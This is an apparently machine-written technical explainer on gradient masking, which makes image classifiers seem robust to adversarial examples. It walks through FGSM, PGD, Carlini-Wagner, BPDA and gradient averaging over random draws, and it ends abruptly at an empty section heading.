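# Gradient masking and how it inflates measured robustness to adversarial examples

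## What attacks, certificates and estimated scores measure

Gradient masking is a property of some machine learning models that makes them appear harder to fool than they are. These models are mostly classifiers, which take an input such as the pixel values of a photograph and return a label. Someone who knows a classifier's internals can often change the label by altering the pixels by amounts too small to see. The altered photograph is called an *adversarial example*. The usual way to find the right alteration is to compute the model's gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter. In a model with masked gradients, adversarial examples still lie close to the original photograph, but a search that follows the gradient misses them, and the person running the search may conclude that the model resists attack.

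Research on adversarial examples in neural networks goes back to 2013, when, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation was an effective way to produce them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) included a much-copied illustration in which a pattern about as faint as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record was added to a photograph of a panda. The network labelled the original a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3 per cent (figures reproduced in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, 2025). Many proposed defences followed, and NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Gradient masking is a common reason why the first tests overstated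 their robustness.

### Threat models and minimum distortion

A claim of robustness means little without a *threat model*, which states how far the attacker may change the input, what they know about the model, and what access they have. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but evaluators assume it to test the worst case.

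Two norms commonly measure the size of a change. If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $\delta = x' - x$ the difference, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Values in the two norms are not directly comparable. On a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, adding 0.1 to every pixel is a change of 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2.8 in $\ell_2$, while turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and concede that neither perfectly matches how similar two pictures look to a person.

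Inside the classifier, each class $i$ receives a score $Z_i(x)$, known as a logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label $C(x)$. The *margin* is the score of the predicted class $c$ minus the score of a rival class $j$, or $Z_c(x) - Z_j(x)$. Misclassification begins when some change to the input pushes a margin below zero, and the surface on which the smallest margin equals zero is the decision boundary. The *minimum distortion* is the distance from the input to that boundary, or more exactly the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

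$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)\}.$$

A correctly classified input has an adversarial example within a budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when $r(x) \le \varepsilon$. For a deep network, the margin is a non-convex function of the pixels and no formula gives $r(x)$ directly, so most evaluations compute an upper or lower bound on $r(x)$.

### Two bounds and an estimate

Carlini and Wagner describe a choice between proving a lower bound on robustness and building attacks that demonstrate an upper bound. Suppose the minimum distortion of an image, the smallest change that alters its label, is 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$, but nobody knows this. The best attack so far needed a change of 0.10. A proof method has returned a *certificate* of 0.01, which is a proved lower bound on the minimum distortion.

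The attack result permits one to say that the minimum distortion is at most 0.10, because the altered image exists and anyone can feed it to the model. It gives no assurance about smaller changes. The certificate permits one to say that no change smaller than 0.01 alters the label, whichever attack someone may invent later, but a change of 0.011 could be harmless or fatal as far as the certificate goes. Together they place the truth somewhere between 0.01 and 0.10, a tenfold range. What an evaluator learns therefore depends on the budget in the threat model:

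| Largest change allowed | Truth | Best attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | No adversarial example | Finds none | Proves there is none |
| 0.02 | No adversarial example | Finds none | Leaves the matter open |
| 0.05 | Adversarial example exists | Finds none | Leaves the matter open |
| 0.12 | Adversarial example exists | Finds one | Leaves the matter open |

At a budget of 0.05, an evaluator who relies on the attack wrongly counts this image as safe. This error raises *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Because the only error a weak attack can make is to miss adversarial examples, robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It also depends on the attack's settings. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes this sensitivity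 and adds that many models lost much of their apparent robustness when Croce and Hein tested them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks.

A weak certificate can only understate robustness, but an estimate of a lower bound can also overstate it. The best-known example is CLEVER, a score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) that divides the margin by a sampled estimate of how fast the margin can change. If the score for the image above were 0.06, it would exceed the true minimum distortion and so would not be a lower bound. It would not establish an upper bound either, because no misclassified image comes with it. A score of 0.02 would be below the minimum, but the evaluator could not tell that from the score alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that average $\ell_2$ scores came close to the average distortions that Carlini and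 Wagner's attack found, and takes this as a sign that the attack is strong. That inference holds only if the score is below the minimum distortion. If useless gradients affect both the score and the attack, the two can agree and both be too high.

### Three attacks and the gradients they need

Training a classifier means reducing a loss $L(x,y)$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Most attacks turn this around and change the input so that the loss rises. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the input:

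$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x,y).$$

If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient component. That gives the attack in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

Tiny changes to many inputs add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, they shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The method finds the most damaging change exactly for logistic regression and approximately for a deep network, where the approximation is often good. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and raised the error of a deep network without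 adversarial training to 89.4 per cent.

FGSM uses the sign of every gradient component at the original input, and those signs must stay informative over the whole distance $\varepsilon$. If the gradient is exactly zero, the formula returns the original image. The step overshoots when the loss rises over a very short distance and then falls, and it ends at an image the model still classifies correctly.

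Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each of them:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat PGD as an approximate way to find the largest loss within the budget. They also made it the core of adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. To test the approximation, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The runs ended at many different points but at very similar loss values, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do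 much better. They added that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

PGD needs a useful gradient along its whole path. A random start can help if the loss is flat or jagged only near the original input, but not if the gradient is useless throughout the allowed region. In that case, agreement between restarts is weak evidence of robustness, because runs that all stall also agree.

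Both methods fix the budget and raise the loss. The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change that works. For a chosen wrong class $t$, its $\ell_2$ version solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second decreases as the logit of class $t$ approaches the largest logit among the other classes, and with $\kappa = 0$ it reaches zero when the two are equal. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack seek a more confident misclassification. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the terms, and the attack searches for the smallest value that still yields an adversarial example. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping, which can flatten the function and leave the optimization stuck.

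This attack needs gradients of differences between logits, and using logits matters a great deal. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the loss $f$ on an MNIST network with no defence. Two of them measured the same gap between classes, one in logits and the other in the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them. With randomly chosen target classes and the change of variables in place, the logit version succeeded in all 1,000 trials and the probability version in 44 per cent. For another of the losses, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so the search began where the gradient was almost zero. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) credits the use of logits with the attack's success against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation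 had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time.

### Gradient masking and the substitute model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) named *gradient masking* in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They applied the term to defences that produce a model which "does not have useful gradients", such as replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar training examples. They objected that an attacker can learn the sensitive directions of such a model without computing its gradient.

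The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, say ten images of each digit, gets the target model's labels for them, and trains a separate network, the *substitute*, on those labels. The attacker then moves each image a short way along the sign of the substitute's gradient for the target's label, and gets the target's labels for the new images too. The new images lie where the substitute's output changes fastest, so their labels help it copy the target's decision boundary. After several rounds of labelling and retraining, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute, whose gradients are available, and submits the results to the target. Adversarial examples often transfer between models with similar boundaries. With 800 label queries, Papernot and colleagues produced examples that an Amazon-hosted model misclassified 96.19 per cent of the time and a Google-hosted one 88.94 per cent. The method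 works even if the target has no gradient. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended it to other kinds of classifier.

When Papernot and colleagues attacked a distilled network with FGSM, the attack failed using the network's own gradients but succeeded using a substitute's. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the budget, but the direct attack had not found them. The results on adversarial training are less clear-cut. A network trained on FGSM examples of size 0.15 misclassified 10.12 per cent of size-0.3 examples computed from its own gradients and 38.54 per cent of those computed from the substitute's, as one would expect from masking. After training at size 0.3, the two rates were 0.91 and 1.31 per cent. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger changes prevents the black-box attack. The figures support this for the one-step attack tested, but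 do not show how well the network would resist a stronger one.

### Masking, real robustness and obfuscated gradients

A defence that works moves the decision boundary away from the input, so the minimum distortion grows. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes masking as changing the gradient while leaving an adversarial example within reach. A single attack cannot distinguish the two cases, because it fails more often in both. Gomes tested networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. A network trained on FGSM examples of twice that size classified 77 per cent of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. Another, trained on PGD examples, classified only 35 per cent correctly under FGSM but 29.5 per cent under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have ranked the less robust network higher.

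*Keep It Real* (2025) tests for masking in another way, using defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. When random noise replaced one compression model's gradient, the defence looked about as robust as before. The real gradient had evidently helped the attack little more than noise did, and the study attributes the apparent robustness to masking.

*Obfuscated gradients* is a narrower term. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use it for masking that necessarily results from a defence's design, for instance from a step with no derivative, randomness or a very long computation. They contrast this with models that learn misleading gradients during training, where no single component causes the masking. Neither term implies an intention to deceive. Designers can break the gradient without noticing, and Athalye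 and colleagues give numerical instability as one way this happens.

Masking can occur without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers in the ordinary way to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. On their three convolutional networks, PGD and two related attacks left some images correctly classified even with no limit on the size of the change. This cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker with no limit can replace a blank bubble with a filled one. Numerical instability had caused the software to compute gradients of zero. Mahmood and colleagues avoided the zeros by using a loss based on the difference between logits, which they describe as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's.

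## Zero and unusable gradients from quantisation, saturation and rounding

Unlike the ballot classifiers, some models have zero gradients by design. One cause is quantisation, which replaces a continuous value with one of a few fixed levels. A constructed example with a single input shows the effect.

### A staircase with a boundary next to it

Let a classifier take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, round it up to the next tenth, and compute its margin from the result:

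$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 10x \rceil}{10}, \qquad m(x) = 11 - 20\,h(x).$$

At $x = 0.495$, $h$ is 0.5 and the margin is 1, so the classification is correct. The margin stays at 1 up to and including $x = 0.5$. Just above 0.5, $h$ jumps to 0.6 and the margin falls to −1. The minimum distortion is therefore 0.005, though strictly a perturbation must exceed this to change the classification.

PGD does not find this. The slope of the margin at 0.495 is zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the update returns the same $x$. The same would happen from any other starting point on the staircase, because every step is flat. An evaluator who ran PGD from the original input with a budget of 0.01, twice the minimum distortion, would count that input as robust. A random start would succeed one time in four, because it can place $x$ anywhere from 0.485 to 0.505 and the model is wrong on the last quarter of that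 range. For an image whose label changed only when fifty pixels had all crossed such a step, a random start would succeed with probability $4^{-50}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. CLEVER, which relies on sampled gradients, would also sample only zeros here.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and colleagues attack such models with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the model and records the value at each layer, and the backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together by the chain rule, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged. On the backward pass, it replaces a layer whose derivative is zero or unusable with a smooth substitute and uses the substitute's derivative.

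For the staircase, the identity function is a reasonable substitute, because $h(x)$ always differs from $x$ by less than 0.1. Its derivative is 1, so the backward pass gives a slope of $-20 \times 1 = -20$, which means that raising $x$ should lower the margin. One step of 0.01 takes $x$ to 0.505, where the true margin is −1 and the attack succeeds. With steps of 0.002, the attack passes through 0.497 and 0.499, where the true margin is still 1, and succeeds at 0.501. The true slope is zero at all of these points, but the substitute gives the right direction because −20 is the average slope of the staircase over many of its steps.

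In general, suppose a network is a chain of layers $f^1, \dots, f^j$ and layer $i$ has no useful derivative. The attacker chooses a differentiable function $s$ with $s(u) \approx f^i(u)$ and computes

$$\nabla_x f \approx J_j \cdots J_{i+1}\; J_s(u)\; J_{i-1} \cdots J_1.$$

Each $J$ is a matrix of one layer's derivatives at the values recorded on the real forward pass, and $u$ is the real input to layer $i$. Many defences put a preprocessor $q$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$ and design it so that $q(x) \approx x$. The identity is then a natural substitute, and the formula reduces to

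$$\nabla_x f(q(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=q(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker processes the image, computes the ordinary classifier's gradient at the processed image, and applies that gradient to the original. Athalye and colleagues point out that this special case amounts to an older technique, the straight-through estimator. They add that BPDA can improve the gradient of a layer that is already differentiable.

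Each BPDA step is only roughly correct, so the attack often needs more iterations. The substitute must also slope the right way. If the staircase were $1 - \lceil 10x \rceil/10$, the identity would send $x$ away from the boundary. The forward pass must still use the original function. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. In the staircase example, this would mean attacking the smooth model $11 - 20x$. Its margin is still 0.9 at $x = 0.505$ and reaches zero only at 0.55, so the attacker would place the boundary eleven times too far away.

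BPDA worked only 45 per cent of the time against Defense-GAN, which uses a generative network to rebuild each image before classification. A failed BPDA attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the evaluator may have chosen a poor substitute.

### Thermometer encoding and input transformations

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence by Buckman and colleagues, turns each pixel value into a row of bits. With $l$ levels, bit $k$ is 1 if the pixel is brighter than $k/l$ and 0 otherwise, so a value of 0.66 at ten levels becomes 1111110000. They wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Gradient descent cannot run directly on bits, so they built an attack, LS-PGA, that searches over the encoded values. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 classifier with the encoding kept 50 per cent accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031,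 or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. When they also trained the classifier on LS-PGA examples, it kept 80 per cent.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a ramp in place of each bit:

$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

The ramp is flat where the bit is 0 and has slope 1 where the bit is 1, so some gradient reaches the pixel. Without adversarial training, the classifier's accuracy fell to 1 per cent at a budget of 0.015 and to 0 per cent at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training, it fell from 80 to 30 per cent. Adversarial training on plain pixels, following Mądry and colleagues, kept about half of the images correct at the same budget, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against LS-PGA, a weak attack, which left the classifier vulnerable to a stronger one.

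The original results already gave reason to doubt the white-box figure. Adversarial examples made on a different network had cut the accuracy of the trained version to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack had left it at 80 per cent. An attacker who knows everything about a model can also use examples made on other networks, so the white-box figure should never have been higher.

Guo and colleagues, also in 2018, used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to test five ways of transforming an image before classifying it. Three were cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variance minimisation, drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The strongest kept more than 60 per cent accuracy in their tests.

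Each transformation returns an image that resembles its input, so the identity is a good substitute for it. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA alone against JPEG compression and the reduction of brightness levels. Against cropping they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws, and against total variance minimisation and quilting they combined the two methods. At the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, every targeted attack succeeded, and the strongest defence's accuracy fell to 0 per cent. Guo and colleagues had credited their results partly to the attacker's ignorance of the random choices made at test time, but the attack required knowing only the distribution of those choices. Athalye and colleagues concede that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process.

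### Why a confident classifier has a small gradient

Quantisation puts a step into the model that anyone can see. Saturation has a similar effect in a model whose every operation is smooth. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

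The derivative of $L$ with respect to a logit is $p_i$ for a wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $p_y - 1$ equals minus the sum of the wrong-class probabilities. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Each term points in the direction that closes the gap between the correct class and one rival, and its weight is that rival's probability. When the softmax output for the correct class is close to 1, all the weights are close to 0. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the weight is $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.0067 for a margin of 5, about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for a margin of 20 and about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ for a margin of 100. When $p_y$ is close to 0, the cross-entropy gradient is usable again, but the attack has already succeeded. An attack that follows the gradient of a probability $p_i$ directly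 gets a near-zero gradient at both extremes, because the derivative of $p_i$ with respect to its own logit is $p_i(1-p_i)$.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so with exact arithmetic and two classes, a component of $10^{-44}$ would have the same effect as a component of 1 if their signs matched. But computers store numbers with limited precision. According to Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, $e^{-\lambda}$ becomes exactly zero once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit.

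Rounding can distort the gradient at smaller margins too. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so at margins above about 17 the probability $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and $p_y - 1$ to exactly 0. The gradient then loses the correct class's part but keeps the rival's, so it may point in a poor direction without being zero. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can also defeat a formal proof of robustness, by finding adversarial examples for verified networks.

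### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation unintentionally produced this kind of saturation. In this method, the softmax divides every logit by a temperature $T$. A first network trains at a high temperature and then labels the training images with its output probabilities. These soft labels carry more information than a single class, for example that a digit has an 80 per cent chance of being a 7 and a 20 per cent chance of being a 1. A second network of the same design trains on the soft labels at the same temperature, in the hope that it will overfit less. The temperature is set back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

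The masking comes from that last step. During training, the softmax divides the logits by $T$, so the second network can produce confident probabilities only if its logits are about $T$ times larger than usual. In use, the logits are no longer divided by $T$, so the softmax receives them at full size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. A margin that would have been 5 becomes 500, and the competing class's probability falls to about $10^{-217}$, which is too small to represent as a 32-bit number. Yet multiplying every logit by 100 leaves their order unchanged, so the decision boundary and the minimum distortion do not change.

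Papernot and his co-authors tested distillation with an attack that uses gradients to choose a few pixels to change at a time. At $T = 100$ it succeeded 0.45 per cent of the time. They ran it on the softmax probabilities, whose gradients had vanished. Running it on the logits, as its original description specified, does not make it work either, because it gives equal weight to changes in all ten logits, even those that have no effect on the label, such as a rise from −100 to −90 in an irrelevant class. Larger logits make the problem worse.

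Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax, which undid the enlargement, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against a network without distillation, it succeeded 86 per cent of the time and changed 45 pixels. They admit the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

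Carlini and Wagner's later attack uses differences between logits. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, these differences and their gradients also become 100 times larger, and the search over the constant $c$ can compensate. Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network that transferred to the distilled one.

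Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also protected against FGSM, a one-step attack, but a gradient of zero would produce the same result. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) found that much simpler attacks than Carlini and Wagner's get past distillation, including TGSM, a relative of FGSM that aims at a chosen class. The derivation above suggests why TGSM works. If the attacker lowers the cross-entropy of a wrong class $t$, the weights in the sum are the probabilities of all classes other than $t$. The predicted class is one of these and has a probability near 1, so the gradient does not vanish at the start.

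### Saturation inside the network

Layers before the final softmax can saturate too. A sigmoid unit computes $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, whose derivative $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$ is close to zero whenever the output is close to 0 or 1. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) proposed training networks with a penalty that pushes the hidden units into these flat regions. The backward pass multiplies one such derivative for every layer, so the product can easily become too small to store.

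In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained a three-layer network with the penalty and examined its gradients. More than 98 per cent of the gradient elements were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9 per cent of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged. FGSM succeeded on 62 per cent of the images that had a nonzero gradient.

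They fixed this by reducing the gain of the sigmoids, the factor that multiplies a unit's input, while computing the gradient. A modest reduction hardly changes units near 0 or 1, but it makes the derivatives large enough to compute reliably. They then fed the resulting images to the original network. In a second network, which used ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs), the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer instead.

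| Network with saturation penalty | Accuracy on clean images | Under plain FGSM | Under FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU units | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code and could not be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. They did show that a network trained in this way can appear almost perfectly robust to FGSM while a slightly altered FGSM fools it on nearly every image.

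### The DLR loss and the ballot classifiers

All of these repairs depend on knowing where the saturation lies. Croce and Hein looked for a loss that does not depend on the size of the logits in the first place. Their *difference of logits ratio*, or DLR, which they published together with AutoAttack in 2020, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the value stays the same and distillation's enlargement cancels out. The denominator needs the third logit. With the second in its place, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image, and the loss would be flat again.

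A ballot classifier has only two classes, so it has no third logit to use in the denominator. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator. The resulting loss is no longer protected against large logits, but it still avoids the softmax, where their zero gradients arose.

They ran PGD for 20 steps on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles and checked for gradients whose every element was zero. A ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained only on clear marks had a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 images. A smaller convolutional network had zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. A linear support vector machine had no zero gradients. For one filled example, the ResNet's logits were 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8, and the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. The correct label is also 1 and 0, so subtracting it from the probabilities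 left a gradient of zero to backpropagate. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 had a wrong-class probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ and a nonzero gradient.

The gap of 97.8 is slightly below the 32-bit limit of 103.3 that Yu and colleagues give. Their limit includes the smallest 32-bit numbers, which have reduced precision, and this would explain the zero if the computation discards those numbers. PyTorch, the software that Mahmood and colleagues used, also carries out some operations in a shorter format with 10 bits of precision instead of 23. This can make zeros more frequent, but they also occur in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A random start may not fix the problem, because zero gradients can recur after the first step.

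To compare the two losses, they ran APGD, a version of PGD that needs no hand-set step size, with each of them. The table gives the robust accuracy of three of their classifiers at four budgets:

| Classifier and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear and borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| | Modified DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
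| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Modified DLR | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0 |
| | Modified DLR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0 |

With cross-entropy, the first ResNet's accuracy rises between 4/255 and 16/255, although the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. The modified DLR loss reduces its accuracy to zero at the smallest budget. The second ResNet appears invulnerable under cross-entropy even when the attacker may change the whole image without limit, and the modified DLR loss corrects this too. But at 16/255 it finds almost no adversarial examples for that network, so the zero gradients do not account for all of the network's apparent resistance to small changes. The support vector machine had no zero gradients, and the two losses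 give matching results for it at every budget shown.

### How much rounding matters on standard benchmarks

The ballot classifiers are an extreme case, with very confident predictions on an easy task. Yu and colleagues examined how far rounding distorts cross-entropy gradients in general. For a correctly classified image, the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two logits has the coefficient $1 - p_{\pi_1}$, the probability left over for the other classes. If the attacker first multiplies all logits by $c$, the coefficient becomes $c(1 - p^c_{\pi_1})$, with probabilities computed from the scaled logits. They bound the relative rounding error by

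$$\delta \le \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\left|c\,(1 - p^c_{\pi_1})\,\nabla_x (z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1})\right|},$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers. They then write $c = t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the current gap between the top two logits, and choose the $t$ that makes the denominator largest.

With two classes the coefficient is $t/(\Delta(1+e^t))$. It is small when $t$ is small, because of the numerator, and when $t$ is large, because of the exponential. It is largest when $t$ is about 1.28. An earlier loss by Yu and Xu, MIFPE, fixed $t$ at 1 on empirical grounds, which in this case brings the coefficient within 4 per cent of its maximum. The new version, T-MIFPE, recomputes $t$ at every iteration, but the two losses give almost the same results in practice, as the small gap would suggest.

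Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 iterations with each loss on published defences. On fifteen CIFAR-10 models from 2019 to 2021, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, T-MIFPE always gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy. For fourteen of them the difference was between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. For the other, neural level sets, robust accuracy fell from 79.12 per cent with cross-entropy to 40.12 per cent with T-MIFPE. Carlini and Wagner's loss gave 40.07 per cent on that model and DLR gave 45.10, so testing with any of the three would have revealed the problem. On all five MNIST models tested, however, these two older losses gave a higher robust accuracy than cross-entropy, so they do not always improve the attack.

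The theory attributes the overestimates to rounding, but the experiments do not isolate that cause. With more than two classes, rescaling the logits also changes the weight each incorrect class receives. This would change the gradient's direction even in exact arithmetic, and may account for part of the gain. The experiments also cover only untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. On most of the CIFAR-10 models, T-MIFPE came within about 0.4 points of an ensemble of attacks that used at least 4,900 iterations. On the model defended with MMA training, it lowered robust accuracy only to 47.05 per cent, while the ensemble lowered it to 39.76. A loss designed to minimise rounding error therefore still overestimated that model's robustness by more than 7 points.

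## Random defences and long computations

Unlike a quantised model, a randomised model has nonzero gradients, but they change with each run because the model randomly crops the image, resizes it or switches off some neurons. Each gradient depends on that run's random choices, together called a *draw*. The model will make a new draw when it classifies the finished adversarial example, so the example has to work for most draws, not just the one used to create it.

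### Averaging over draws

Let $L_t(x)$ be the loss in a run with draw $t$. The attacker wants to raise its expected value over all draws. If there are finitely many draws with probabilities $p_t$, the expected loss is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[L_t(x)] = \sum_t p_t\, \nabla_x L_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x L_t(x)].$$

The same exchange is valid for continuous noise if the loss is smooth enough. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT), which Athalye and other co-authors introduced in 2017, estimates the right-hand side by averaging the gradients of $k$ independent draws:

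$$\hat{g}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L_{t_i}(x).$$

Each gradient in the sum is correct on average, so $\hat{g}_k$ is too. If one component of a single gradient has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $k$ of them has variance $k\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $k$ divides the variance by $k^2$. The average therefore has variance $\sigma^2/k$ and a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

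Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 in 40 per cent of draws and −1 in the other 60 per cent. Its average is $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, so brightening the pixel raises the expected loss. A single draw is more likely than not to suggest the opposite:

| Draws averaged | Typical error | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 99.9% |

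Running PGD for longer does not help here, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient. With one random draw per step, it darkens the pixel in six steps out of ten, so the pixel drifts the wrong way however many steps PGD takes. The attacker has to average the gradients from several draws before taking the sign.

### Random resizing and random pruning

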